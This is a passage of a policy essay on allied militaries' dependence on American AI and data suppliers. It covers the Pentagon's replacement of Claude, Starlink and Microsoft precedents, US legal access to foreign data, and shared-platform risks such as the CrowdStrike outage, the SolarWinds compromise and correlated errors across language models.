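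A week later Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar is in a position to know, but he also sells the platform and has reason to present the change as painless. Nobody has published a comparison of analysts' work before and after the replacement.

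The Pentagon does not appear to have disclosed what the replacement cost. The $200m ceiling on Anthropic's agreement covered what Anthropic would supply, not the retesting and staff time needed to remove it, so it can't be used to estimate that cost. The cost to Anthropic may have been larger, since the company says the blacklisting lost it billions of dollars in business.

The seven-month figure comes from an orderly change made by a very powerful customer. The Pentagon could keep using Claude in the meantime, and several rivals wanted the work. A small ally whose supplier stopped overnight would have neither advantage, though it would also have far fewer systems to change. The figure also applies only to the model, which is much easier to replace than a platform such as Maven. The Pentagon could swap one company's model for another's partly because Palantir's platform stayed the same, so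 the change may even have strengthened Palantir's position.

The blacklisting has not made Claude unavailable to allies on the same platform. Palantir still works with Anthropic, according to *Palantir CTO says he doesn't regret working with Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). But Palantir might test and support the Pentagon's preferred models first, because the Pentagon is a much larger customer. An ally could then lose a model it likes because of a dispute it had no part in.

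### Google, Starlink and Microsoft

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven after its employees protested was less abrupt. In June 2018 the company told its staff that it would not renew its contract when it expired in March 2019. That gave the Pentagon nine months to find other contractors, and the programme continued. Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025, and its models are now among those that have replaced Claude.

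Ukraine has had much less warning from SpaceX, whose Starlink satellites provide internet access to Ukrainian troops. In September 2022 Elon Musk, who runs the company, refused a Ukrainian request to switch on coverage near Russian-occupied Crimea for an attack by naval drones. He said agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. In July 2025 Reuters reported that he had also ordered engineers to cut coverage around Kherson later in September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and that soldiers lost contact with their drones. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In February 2023 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine using Starlink to control drones.

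Ukraine kept using Starlink because nothing else could replace it at the same scale. In June 2023 the Pentagon announced a contract with SpaceX to provide the service, and the New York Times reported that the deal let the Pentagon decide where some terminals worked. This shifted some of Ukraine's dependence from Musk to the US government, which suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine less than two years later.

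In November 2026 Ukraine reported more serious disruptions to its SpaceX service, along the entire front line and in occupied territory, according to The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*. The Reuters article does not give a cause. A technical fault, Russian interference or a decision by SpaceX could have caused the disruptions, so they should not count as a second case of a company restricting Ukraine. They do show how hard it is for a customer, and especially for outsiders, to tell a deliberate limit from a breakdown.

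Microsoft provides the closest precedent for an American AI company withdrawing services from an allied army. In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of a huge number of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company continued its other work for Israel, including cyber security.

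Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's data. It learned of the problem from journalists, which suggests even a company running a service on its own servers may not know what an army is doing with it. According to the Guardian, the unit moved the data off Microsoft's servers within days of the first report and planned to use Amazon's. If that is right, Microsoft's withdrawal probably did not end the surveillance.

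### What an ally could do in reply

The US government could respond to Anthropic by excluding it from military work, threatening to compel it under the Defense Production Act, and writing "any lawful use" into every later AI contract, as Hegseth had ordered in January. An allied government can exclude Anthropic from its own contracts, but it cannot force Anthropic, a San Francisco company, to supply it.

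An allied government's business gives it little influence over a company whose customers are mostly civilians. Microsoft gave up business with an important Israeli military unit, and protests by employees and the public probably mattered more to it than the revenue. A company has to consider how other armed forces will react if it abandons one of them, but Starlink's customers have mostly stayed because they lack a good alternative.

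Diplomacy worked to some extent for Ukraine, which got a more dependable arrangement once the Pentagon was paying. But an ally that asks Washington to press a supplier depends on Washington approving of the ally's actions. In a dispute like the one over Unit 8200, another US administration might side with the company.

An ally can best protect itself in the contract, before its staff depend on the product. The most useful clause would require the company to keep supplying the service for a fixed period after either side ends the agreement. Hegseth simply demanded six months from Anthropic, and even that proved slightly too short. Wei and Shu also recommend the right to keep a particular version and return to an earlier one, which would protect a customer against an update that changes the model's answers. The contract should state whose law decides what is "lawful", since the United States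 and its allies have accepted different treaties and have different privacy rules. A company can still break its promises, but it would owe damages and find it harder to win the next contract.

Allies can also ask to test a model for refusals before they buy it. The Pentagon tested each new version of Claude before approving it, without Anthropic supervising. An ally that does the same with realistic requests can find many of the tasks the model will refuse, and still have time to choose another. Testing will not find every refusal, because models are unpredictable and an operation may involve requests that nobody thought to try.

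### Refusals as a check on misuse

Some people see a supplier's power to refuse as a safeguard. Officers can refuse an unlawful order, but software that replaces their staff work will usually carry it out. A company that understands a model's weaknesses may also see a danger that its customer has missed. For this reason, Anthropic's warning about autonomous weapons should be taken seriously, even by those who dispute its right to enforce the limit.

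The cases suggest that refusal is a weak way to prevent misuse. Project Maven continued after Google objected, Unit 8200 reportedly moved its data within days, and the Pentagon found other models within seven months. As long as one capable company accepts the work, another company's refusal mainly causes delay. Refusal is more effective when the product has no close substitute, as Ukraine found with Starlink. But the lack of a substitute also makes refusal dangerous to the customer, which in Ukraine's case was defending itself against an invasion.

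Refusing in public may have more lasting effects. The dispute showed Congress and voters the Pentagon's demands and the gaps in OpenAI's limits, and they can change the law for every supplier. A refusal that is secret, or that an army discovers during an operation, does not have this benefit. The better check is therefore a limit that both sides have put in writing and that the customer has had time to plan around. Such a limit is hard to enforce, however, because Anthropic could not have seen a breach on the Pentagon's networks.

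These limits are unlikely to give allied citizens much protection. Anthropic's refusal covered surveillance of Americans, and the same terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. A German or British government that wants to protect its citizens from this kind of surveillance will have to write the limit into its own laws and contracts.

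## Who can reach the data

German law can limit what the German government does with its citizens' data, but an American intelligence agency does not answer to German courts. The data's location is only one of four things that decide who can read it, yet when critics ask about foreign access, ministers usually reply that the data stays in the country.

### Four tests of data control

The other three are whose laws the company must obey, who holds the encryption keys (the secret numbers that unscramble the data), and who has working access, meaning an account that lets an engineer or administrator see or change the data.

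A ministry can store its data in its own country and still lack control over who can reach it. For example, an allied ministry might keep a database of ammunition stocks in a domestic data centre run by an American company. A US court can order the company to produce data it controls. The company's software also creates and keeps the encryption keys. If a search of the database fails, an engineer in another country may log in as an administrator and look through the records to find the fault.

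| Test | The ministry passes if | Common weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Location | All servers and backups are in the country | Copies made for testing or repairs |
| Law | No company that can read the data answers to a foreign court | A local subsidiary with a foreign parent |
| Keys | Only the ministry can decrypt the data | A platform has to decrypt records to search them |
| Working access | Only the ministry's own staff can log in | Faults that only the supplier's engineers can fix |

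In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft's legal director in France, whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never give French citizens' data to the US government without French approval. Carniaux, who was under oath, said he could not, but added that this had never happened.

Encryption protects stored files well, because a thief who steals an encrypted disk cannot read it without the key. But a platform that works out which lorries a brigade can move must first decrypt the records in a computer's memory, where whoever runs the computer may be able to read them. Some processors can decrypt data in a sealed area that the machine's owner is not supposed to see, but researchers have broken several versions of this protection.

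Even the Pentagon has had problems with who maintains its systems. In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica revealed that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems. American "digital escorts" entered the commands for them, and some escorts lacked the skill to tell whether a command was harmful. Microsoft ended the practice within days, and no leak from it is publicly known.

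Thomas Daum objected to Palantir because industry staff would have access to Germany's national database. He confirmed on 28 April 2026 that the German armed forces would not choose the company for their planned military cloud, according to Grosswald's *Bundeswehr Will Not Use Palantir for Military Cloud and AI Project*. Palantir replied that customers can install and run its software without its staff on site, as osna.fm's *German Military Rejects Palantir, Pivots to Domestic and European Tech* reported. This answers Daum's objection only if Palantir's staff do not need remote access either.

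### What prosecutors can demand

The CLOUD Act of 2018 helps prosecutors collect evidence of crimes, and section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act helps intelligence agencies learn about foreigners. Critics of American suppliers often cite the two as if they were one power.

The CLOUD Act grew out of a drug case. In 2013 American investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for emails on a server in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 a federal appeals court agreed that the warrant did not apply abroad. Congress passed the CLOUD Act while the Supreme Court was considering the case. A provider must now produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", whichever country the server is in.

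Suppose American prosecutors suspect an arms maker of bribing an official in an allied ministry, and the official's messages are on an American company's servers in Europe. To get the messages, the prosecutors have to persuade a judge that they probably contain evidence of a crime. If the judge issues a warrant, the prosecutors serve it on the company in the United States, which must retrieve the messages and hand them over. The judge can also forbid the company to tell the ministry.

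The company could contest the warrant by arguing that the request is too broad, that the company does not control the data, or that the law does not cover it because it does not offer communications, storage or processing to the public. A company that only sold software for the ministry's own servers would have a strong case on the last two grounds.

A company can also object that disclosure conflicts with foreign law, but this objection is stronger for some allies than others. The CLOUD Act gives the company 14 days to object if the customer is foreign and disclosure might break the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. Britain's agreement took effect in 2022 and Australia's in 2024. Britain's also bars American orders made under it from targeting people in Britain, but the United States can still use other legal powers. If a country has no agreement, the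 company can still ask the court to weigh the two countries' interests, but the result is harder to predict.

The CLOUD Act is a poor tool for spying on an ally's military plans, because those plans are rarely evidence of an American crime. Since 2017, the Justice Department has also told prosecutors to ask an organisation for its own data before going to its cloud provider, where practical.

### What intelligence agencies can demand

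Section 702 is the more serious worry for a defence ministry. Congress passed it in 2008 and renewed it at each deadline up to April 2024, when Congress widened the law and extended it for two years. Collection can continue after a deadline passes because authorisations last up to a year.

Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, as amended in 2024, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify the kinds of foreign intelligence they want. A secret court reviews these certifications and the rules for choosing targets and handling the data collected, but it does not approve individual targets. The target must be a foreigner whom the agency reasonably believes to be abroad, and need not be suspected of a crime. An allied defence official can qualify, because foreign intelligence includes information about another government that matters to American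 defence or foreign policy. The government then sends the provider a directive requiring it to help in secret.

A provider can ask the court to cancel or change a directive. Yahoo challenged similar orders under an earlier law and lost in 2008, after the government had asked for fines of $250,000 a day. The customer cannot realistically challenge a directive because it does not know one exists. The allies noticed within hours when Washington cut off two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, but an order to disclose data could stay secret for years.

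In 2024 Congress extended the definition of a provider to include many companies with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. It is not publicly settled whether the new definition covers a company that maintains a data platform on an allied army's own servers.

Allies have some reason to worry about being targets. In 2014 the Washington Post published a secret certification from 2010 that listed 193 countries as of valid intelligence interest. The exceptions were Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A country's place on the list does not prove that anyone spied on it, and there is no public evidence that the United States has used section 702 to get an ally's military data from a software supplier. But a section 702 directive to a supplier would be secret, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring. American agencies can also spy on an ally without its supplier's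 help, so buying American software adds to a risk that already existed.

### What the company could hand over

A supplier can only disclose what it has or can get.

| Arrangement | What the supplier could hand over |
|---|---|
| Supplier stores the data and holds the keys | Readable records and logs of who used them |
| Supplier stores the data, but only the ministry holds the keys | Scrambled files, with details such as their size, date and owner |
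| Ministry runs the servers, but the supplier's engineers can log in | Possibly whatever the engineers can see, though the law is unsettled |
| Ministry's own staff run a system disconnected from outside networks | Sales and support records, but not the data in the system |

The second row describes storage. If the supplier's servers also run the platform, they must use the ministry's keys while running it, so the protection is weaker.

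The Justice Department says the CLOUD Act gives it no new power to make companies decrypt data. It is less clear whether the department could make them write software to get around encryption. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order requiring Apple to help unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone, and Apple fought the order. The FBI then found another way into the phone and dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on the question.

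Some critics fear that Washington could secretly make a supplier add a spying function to an update. There is no public evidence that this has happened to an allied army. On a disconnected system, the altered software would have no easy way to send data out. On a connected system, NATO's control over updates would help, although its staff would struggle to check every change in such a large program. A ministry that keeps its system disconnected has to find people who can keep it working.

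### Leaks that need no order

A supplier's engineers sometimes copy a customer's real records to the supplier's own computers to reproduce a fault. *Schutz der sensitiven Daten bei externen IT-Partnern des VBS*, an audit by the Swiss defence ministry's Interne Revision VBS, warned that the ministry's many outside IT suppliers might hold sensitive data in their development and test systems. The auditors pointed to a ransomware attack in May 2023 on Xplain, which makes software for Swiss police forces. The attackers published what they stole, and the Swiss federal cyber security office later counted about 65,000 government documents among the files. Xplain was a Swiss company, so using a domestic supplier did not prevent the leak.

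Usage logs record who opened which tool, when and for how long. They can be revealing even if they contain no military data, because planners who suddenly start working through the night are probably preparing something. Suppliers commonly collect such logs to maintain and improve their products. Palantir delivers updates through a system called Apollo, which tracks the versions and condition of the installations connected to it. The public does not know what logs, if any, leave the British or NATO installations.

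The ontology can be sensitive even without any records in it. If it has an entry for decoy air-defence batteries, the army probably has some. If it ties each undersea cable to a particular repair ship, it shows part of the plan for responding to an attack on the cables. Engineers who help build the ontology learn all this, and they remember it when they move to another customer.

Suppliers also learn from their customers how to improve their products. Alec McShane, who manages Palantir's business operations in Europe, said that its long-standing Swiss partners had "significantly shaped" how the products developed, according to Swissinfo's *Why Palantir is becoming a risky bet for Switzerland*. He was talking about private companies, for which this is normal. Supporters of a common military platform can count it as an advantage, since a method that works for one army may soon help another,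 but the first army may prefer to keep the method to itself.

A model that runs on its developer's servers poses a more direct problem, because users' questions contain data. If an allied cyber agency asks such a model to examine a flaw in the agency's network, anyone who can read the question learns of the flaw before the agency has fixed it. Contracts can require the developer to keep nothing. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, as evidence in a copyright case, but it exempted customers whose agreements kept OpenAI from storing their chats.

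### What a supplier could learn from many allies

Palantir's customers include NATO, Britain, Poland and Lithuania. If it received usage logs from all of them, it might see planners in Warsaw, Vilnius and Brunssum working through the same night while Polish staff asked for urgent help with a fuel database. Together, these details would suggest that the allies were preparing for a crisis, even if none of them was secret by itself.

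The same logs would have commercial value because a supplier could use them to see how many applications each army had built and estimate how hard it would be for that army to leave, perhaps better than the army's own negotiators could. The supplier also knows what every other customer pays.

There is no public evidence that Palantir has combined its defence customers' data or logs in this way, or passed such conclusions to Washington. Doing so would also risk losing many of those customers if they found out.

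Companies have revealed military secrets by combining ordinary records. In November 2017 the fitness company Strava published a world map of its users' runs and bicycle rides. The map left out their names, but in January 2018 a student noticed that it showed the outlines of military bases in Syria and Afghanistan, where soldiers had been jogging.

Governments have also used a trusted supplier to spy on its customers. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought it in 1970 and rigged many of the machines so that they could read the messages. According to the Washington Post, which helped reveal the operation in 2020, the targets included the NATO members Spain, Greece, Turkey and Italy. Palantir is a public company with known owners, and nobody has shown that its software contains anything similar, but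 Crypto AG's customers also went decades without proof that their machines were rigged.

### The Swiss army's assessment

In June 2024 Palantir's European head, Louis Mosley, approached the chief of the Swiss army, Thomas Süssli, at a security conference in Singapore. He offered a live demonstration and mentioned an application that measures the readiness of military units. The Army Staff, which supports the army chief, then commissioned an internal report on whether the army could use Palantir's tools, which Süssli received in early December 2024. *Wie hartnäckig Palantir die Schweiz umwarb* (Fichter, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) revealed the report to the public a year later. The investigation, for the Swiss magazine Republik, was based partly on 59 freedom-of-information requests.

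The report, about 20 pages long, called the software's capabilities "impressive" but warned that using it would increase dependence on an American supplier and could cause Switzerland to lose control of its data. It said it was unclear who would be able to see data shared with Palantir. It also warned that statistical patterns might cast suspicion on innocent people. It concluded that the army should consider alternatives and do without Palantir.

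Accounts differ on how certain the Swiss army's experts were about American access. Republik quoted them as writing that there was a "possibility" ("Möglichkeit") that the US government and its intelligence services could view sensitive data. Harici's *Palantir sues Swiss magazine over reports of military data security concerns* attributes to them the stronger claim that blocking access would be technically impossible. *The Hat in the Square*, an opinion article in Fair Observer, says Swiss officials found Palantir's systems "fundamentally incompatible" with the country's sovereignty, even on servers in Switzerland.

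The quoted sentence supports only the weaker version. It gives Palantir's American headquarters as the reason for concern and does not describe a technical fault. By that reasoning, any American supplier that can reach the data raises the same concern. The claim that nobody could block access is doubtful for a disconnected system that only Swiss staff can enter. The Swiss defence ministry later told Republik that the wording reflected a "precautionary" weighing of risks, which also fits the weaker version.

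None of this changes the recommendation, because an army can reject a product on the risk that a foreign agency might read its data, even without proof that it will, particularly if it can do without the product. Switzerland is also neutral and outside NATO, so it gains less than Poland from using the same platform as its neighbours. The Swiss army has turned Palantir down five times, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss army rejected US tech firm Palantir on five occasions*.

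### Palantir against Republik

Palantir told the journalists that the army's fears were unfounded and that customers always keep full control over their data and any analysis of it. In December 2025 it published a long "correction" in German, accusing the journalists of false statements. Heise's *Palantir vs. the "Republik"* reported that the company then demanded that Republik print its replies, citing "significant inaccuracies". The magazine refused, and in January 2026 Palantir and its Swiss subsidiary went to the Zurich commercial court to have replies to 23 passages in two articles printed.

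The court rejected 22 of the 23 requests on 4 June. It granted the one about the origins of Foundry, which Republik had said Palantir first developed to fight insurgents in Afghanistan and Iraq. In *„Die Republik“ setzt sich gegen Palantir durch*, Kurz (2026) took the judgment to mean that the magazine's account of Palantir's sales efforts was factually correct. Palantir had decided by the end of June not to appeal, according to Swissinfo's *Palantir accepts ruling in dispute with Swiss magazine Republik* (2026).

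The judgment of the Handelsgericht des Kantons Zürich (2026) does not settle whether American agencies could see Swiss data. Under Swiss law, people and companies can demand that their reply to factual statements that directly affect them be published, but they cannot do so for opinions, and the reply has to contradict a fact in the article. The court treated the army's advice to avoid Palantir as an opinion. The judges noted that Palantir had not disputed the report's individual criticisms in the case, or claimed that the report reached a different conclusion. The judgment therefore confirms what the army's staff wrote, but not that Palantir accepted their reasons, which it had already rejected in public.

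### What London and NATO have promised

Luke Pollard assured Parliament that Britain's military data stays in the country under the ministry's control, which meets the location test. "Control" may also cover encryption keys and working access, but he did not say who holds the keys or which engineers can log in. Britain cannot fully pass the law test while the supplier has an American parent company and its staff can read the data.

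British law gives the company a reason to resist an American order. A contractor's employee who disclosed classified defence information without permission could be prosecuted under the Official Secrets Act. An engineer in London might therefore refuse an instruction from headquarters, and the company could argue in an American court that complying would put its staff at risk of prosecution in Britain. The court could still penalise the parent company for failing to comply.

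Colonel David gave more specific assurances as director of NATO's Maven team. He says the data is on NATO's own servers and NATO controls every update. If so, Palantir would find it hard to hand the data over from the United States. But Palantir's engineers work on the system alongside NATO's staff, and neither side has published what those engineers can see.

A secret order may make little difference to data that NATO's members have already put into Maven. The officer who commands NATO's operations has always been an American, and David is also American. Americans can see much of this data as part of their jobs. The four tests matter more for the data each country keeps in its own systems, such as records of its ammunition stocks, reports from its agents and its doubts about an ally.

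### Why allies share data at all

A shared platform lets allies combine their intelligence quickly, but anyone who gets into it can take more than they could have stolen from any one country. For example, Norwegian radar might detect a ship leaving a Russian port and lose it a day later. A Danish patrol might photograph a ship that is not broadcasting its position, and Polish intelligence might know who owns it. None of the three countries could tell on its own that the ship was heading for an undersea cable, but a shared platform could join their reports while there was still time to send someone.

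Chatham House's *For NATO’s collective defence, Europe must lead on data sharing* (2025) argues that European countries should share more data through NATO despite the risks of American infrastructure. Its practical reasons are that Europe cannot leave American suppliers quickly, that a fully European system might take decades, and that separate national systems could split the alliance. It also acknowledges that allies can mishandle one another's secrets. Better control of servers, keys and engineers' accounts would not have prevented the leak of March 2025, when senior American officials discussed planned air strikes on Yemen in a group chat to which one of them had accidentally added a journalist.

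A country can share some of its data and withhold the rest. Norway can give NATO the ship's position without revealing its radar's range, and Poland can name the ship's owner without revealing its source. Each can keep the underlying records on a separate national system, with its own keys and staff. The drawback is that someone has to decide what to release, and a planner may have to wait for the answer.

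## When one fault reaches every army at once

Allies that share a platform are exposed to common-mode failure, in which one cause disables several systems at once because they have a component in common. If Norway, Denmark and Poland all ran the same software, one fault could leave none of them able to follow a suspicious ship, whereas if each ran different software, the other two could still follow it after a fault in Norway's.

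### The arithmetic of failing together

Engineers who design safety equipment usually estimate this risk with the beta-factor model, which Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, describes. Let λ be the rate at which one system fails from any cause, and λc the rate at which it fails from a cause that hits all the others too. The beta factor is the shared part as a fraction of the whole:

β = λc / λ

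The chance that every user fails together in a given year is then about β times the chance that one user fails.

Suppose ten allies each have a 2% chance of a serious outage in any year. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one ally has an outage is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The chance that all ten do is 0.02¹⁰, which is effectively zero. If they all depend on one system and every failure reaches all of them, all ten have an outage in 2% of years and none do in the other 98%.

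| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Years in which some ally is hit | Years in which all ten are hit | Average outages per year, all allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | Almost never | 0.2 |
| 10% | 17% | 0.2% | 0.2 |
| 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.2 |
| 100% | 2% | 2% | 0.2 |

The allies suffer the same number of outages on average in every row. With separate systems, one ally has an outage roughly every five years, and the other nine can lend it staff or watch its waters. If all ten share a single system, they all have an outage at once about every fifty years and none can help the others, so ten simultaneous outages are probably more than ten times as bad as one.

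β is hard to choose. The international safety standard IEC 61508 has a checklist of about 40 questions for setting it, which gives values between 0.5% and 10% depending on the equipment. Those figures would be much too low for ten armies running one product. The checklist assigns a lower β for physical separation and different technology, while Rausand's list of things that make systems fail together includes the same software, maintenance staff and procedures. Copies of a program contain the same bug from the first day, whereas identical pumps may wear out years apart. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, adapted the model to software in digital control systems.

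The model also includes only failures that hit one user or all of them. Most real failures of widely used software have hit more than one user but not all.

### A faulty update

CrowdStrike sells security software that monitors computers for signs of an attack, and it regularly sends customers small files describing new attack methods. In February 2024 it added a feature whose files could refer to 21 pieces of information about an event. By mistake, the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. This caused no trouble for months because the early files accepted any value for the 21st. On 19 July a new file required a particular value. When the program tried to check it, it read past the end of its data and crashed, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). Because part of the program runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed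 too.

Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reported that CrowdStrike's faulty file was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that it affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. But many belonged to organisations that run critical services. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reported an estimate by the insurer Parametrix that one in four Fortune 500 companies were disrupted, including all the airlines, and that together they lost $5.4 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages* (2024) noted that the outages also hit hospitals and emergency services.

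CrowdStrike had tested the feature several times, but its test files also accepted any value in the 21st field. It has since begun releasing such files in stages, starting with a small group of customers, and lets customers decide when to install them.

The CrowdStrike outage does not seem to have disrupted the American armed forces. General Charles Brown, then their most senior officer, said that day that he had heard of "no impact" on operations, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD ‘monitoring’ networks in wake of CrowdStrike outage*. The Defense Health Agency had no problems because it did not use the software. The Pentagon would not discuss its networks, so outsiders cannot tell whether other parts of it avoided problems for the same reason. Brown expected adversaries to study the outage as a way to "put sand into gears" when American forces respond to a crisis.

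Allies could copy CrowdStrike's remedy and stagger updates. If NATO controls every update to Maven, as Maven's programme director says, one headquarters could install each new version a few days before the rest. A fault like CrowdStrike's would show up there within minutes, but the other headquarters would go without the security fixes for those days.

Releasing updates in stages would not catch a fault that appears only under wartime conditions. A platform might work well through every exercise and fail on the first night that all its users log in at once. A crisis would put every ally's copy under the same strain at the same time, so copies running different versions might still fail together.

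Buying from several companies does not always prevent simultaneous failures either. On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages, which Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called unusual. They first reported problems within about 80 minutes of one another and recovered in two to three hours, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, apologised to the "compute partners" that rent its computers. One of these is Anthropic, which makes Claude and had agreed in May to use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*.

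Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* reported that Anthropic did not say whether Claude's trouble came from SpaceXAI's data centre. No public explanation links OpenAI's outage to the other two, and it may have been a coincidence. Users who leave a failed service can also overload the ones that still work, which Rausand would class as a cascading failure. Whatever happened that morning, a ministry that kept Claude as its backup for Grok could have lost both to a fault in one building, and it might have found no sign of that risk in its two contracts. A model on the ministry's own servers would have kept running during such a fault.

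### A compromised supplier

An update that an attacker has tampered with can be harder to notice than one that is merely faulty. According to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software monitors computer networks, as early as January 2019. The intruders hid their own code in Orion updates, which SolarWinds then sent to its customers. Nearly 18,000 customers received a tainted update, and the Russians chose a much smaller number to spy on, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*. Nobody raised the alarm until late 2020, after the security company FireEye found intruders in its own network.

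By breaking into one supplier, SolarWinds, Russia gained a way into several allied governments. The known victims include nine US government agencies, among them the State Department and the agency that looks after American nuclear weapons. The Russians also got into six EU institutions and a few British public bodies, according to EuRepoC (2024), a database of cyber incidents. NATO had to check its own systems, Security Affairs reported in *NATO is checking its systems to determine the impact of SolarWinds hack*.

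The intruders are known to have broken into well under 1% of the nearly 18,000 customers that received the tainted update to SolarWinds' Orion software. That share is a poor guide to what would happen if a supplier of military software were compromised, because the intruders had little interest in most of those customers, whereas an intruder inside a company that sells to armies would be interested in almost all of its customers. Among EU institutions, the intruders got into six of the 14 that ran Orion, according to The Record's *SolarWinds hack affected six EU agencies*.

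The precautions against a faulty update do little against a deliberately tainted one. Releasing Orion's updates in stages would not have exposed the tainted code, because the software kept working. Customers that installed updates promptly, as security experts advise, let the intruders in sooner. Keeping a military platform off outside networks would make spying harder, but tainted code could still sabotage the system at a time its makers had set in advance.

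The clean-up is also less certain. CrowdStrike could count the computers that were working again, but in 2022 the GAO auditors warned that the intruders might still have undetected access, according to SC Media's *Statutory restrictions hindered federal response to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange*. After a similar attack on a shared platform, each ally would have to decide whether to trust its own copy, and whether to accept data from allies that had not finished checking theirs.

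### The same mistake in every headquarters

The allies' software could also work as designed and still mislead all of them. Suppose an enemy parks inflatable missile launchers in a field, and three allies each use an AI model to examine satellite images of it. Each model has a 10% chance of mistaking the decoys for real launchers. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least two of the three allies are fooled is 2.8%. That chance rises to nearly 6% if half of each model's errors have a common cause, and to 10% if all three allies use the same model on the same images.

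Agreement may also give the allies false confidence. A commander who receives the same warning from three allied governments will treat it as three pieces of evidence, even though all three may be repeating the output of one model. There is no well-documented case of an enemy deceiving several armies through a shared model, so the evidence comes from civilian uses.

Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers algorithmic monoculture. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan gave the standard account in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), using the example of two firms that hire from the same pool. An algorithm ranks the candidates more accurately than either firm's own recruiters, so each firm gains by adopting it. But when both adopt it, the firm that picks second has to choose from the same flawed list, whereas its own recruiters would have judged the remaining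 candidates independently. The two firms together can therefore hire worse staff than if both had kept their less accurate recruiters.

The result applies only loosely to allies, who do not compete for satellite images as firms compete for recruits, but they face the same conflict between individual and joint interests. Each ally can sensibly pick the most accurate model, but if they all pick the same one, the alliance loses its independent assessments.

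*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated a limit on how much overall welfare monoculture could cost one kind of hiring market, and concluded that the risk there did not seem grave. But overall welfare is the total outcome for everyone in the market, while an alliance worries most about the rare occasion when all its members are wrong about an attack.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

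If allies used different models, they might again be able to give each other second opinions without losing accuracy. For many tasks, several equally accurate models disagree about individual cases, as *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) explains in its review of earlier work. A ministry would still need to find out whether the models it can buy differ in this way.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that different models often make the same mistakes. They compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong options. In a second set, of 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for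 guessing.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, made more of the same mistakes. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies. One model from Google and one from the smaller company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. This makes it harder for allies to have both the best model and an independent check on it, because the models good enough to serve as a check are also the most likely to share its errors.

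Kim and colleagues also used one model to mark another's answers. The marking model tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. An army that used a second model to review the first model's intelligence summaries would have the same problem.

Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, warns against reading too much into agreement between models. Two unrelated models may both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, and so agree more often than their accuracy alone would predict. Kim and colleagues avoid part of this problem by counting only questions that both models got wrong, but the models may still agree because one wrong option is more tempting than the others.

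An enemy can design decoys so that the wrong answer looks right. During an attack, it matters little why two models make the same error, but the reason affects the remedy. If they err together because they learned from similar data, an ally can look for a model trained on different data. If the decoy simply looks like a missile launcher from above, another image model probably won't help, and the ally needs a different kind of evidence, such as radar or a report from someone near the field.

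These measurements are indirect evidence about military systems, because they cover language models available by early 2025, mostly on exam questions, and none of the tests involved an opponent trying to deceive the models. Still, the measurements show that a ministry should test how often two models fail on the same realistic cases before it counts them as independent.

### What a common system does better

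In the beta-factor table, each ally has a 2% chance of an outage whatever it buys. Supporters of a common system can reject that assumption. A supplier with many customers can afford a larger security team than any small ally, and when it finds a flaw it can send one fix to everyone. Ten allies with ten products would need ten teams to notice the flaw, and the weakest team might never find it.

Some evidence suggests that organisations manage risks from their technology suppliers badly when left to do it alone. In 2020, none of 23 US government agencies had fully adopted the recommended practices for managing these risks, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2021). Small allied ministries have less money and fewer specialists, so they are unlikely to have done much better.

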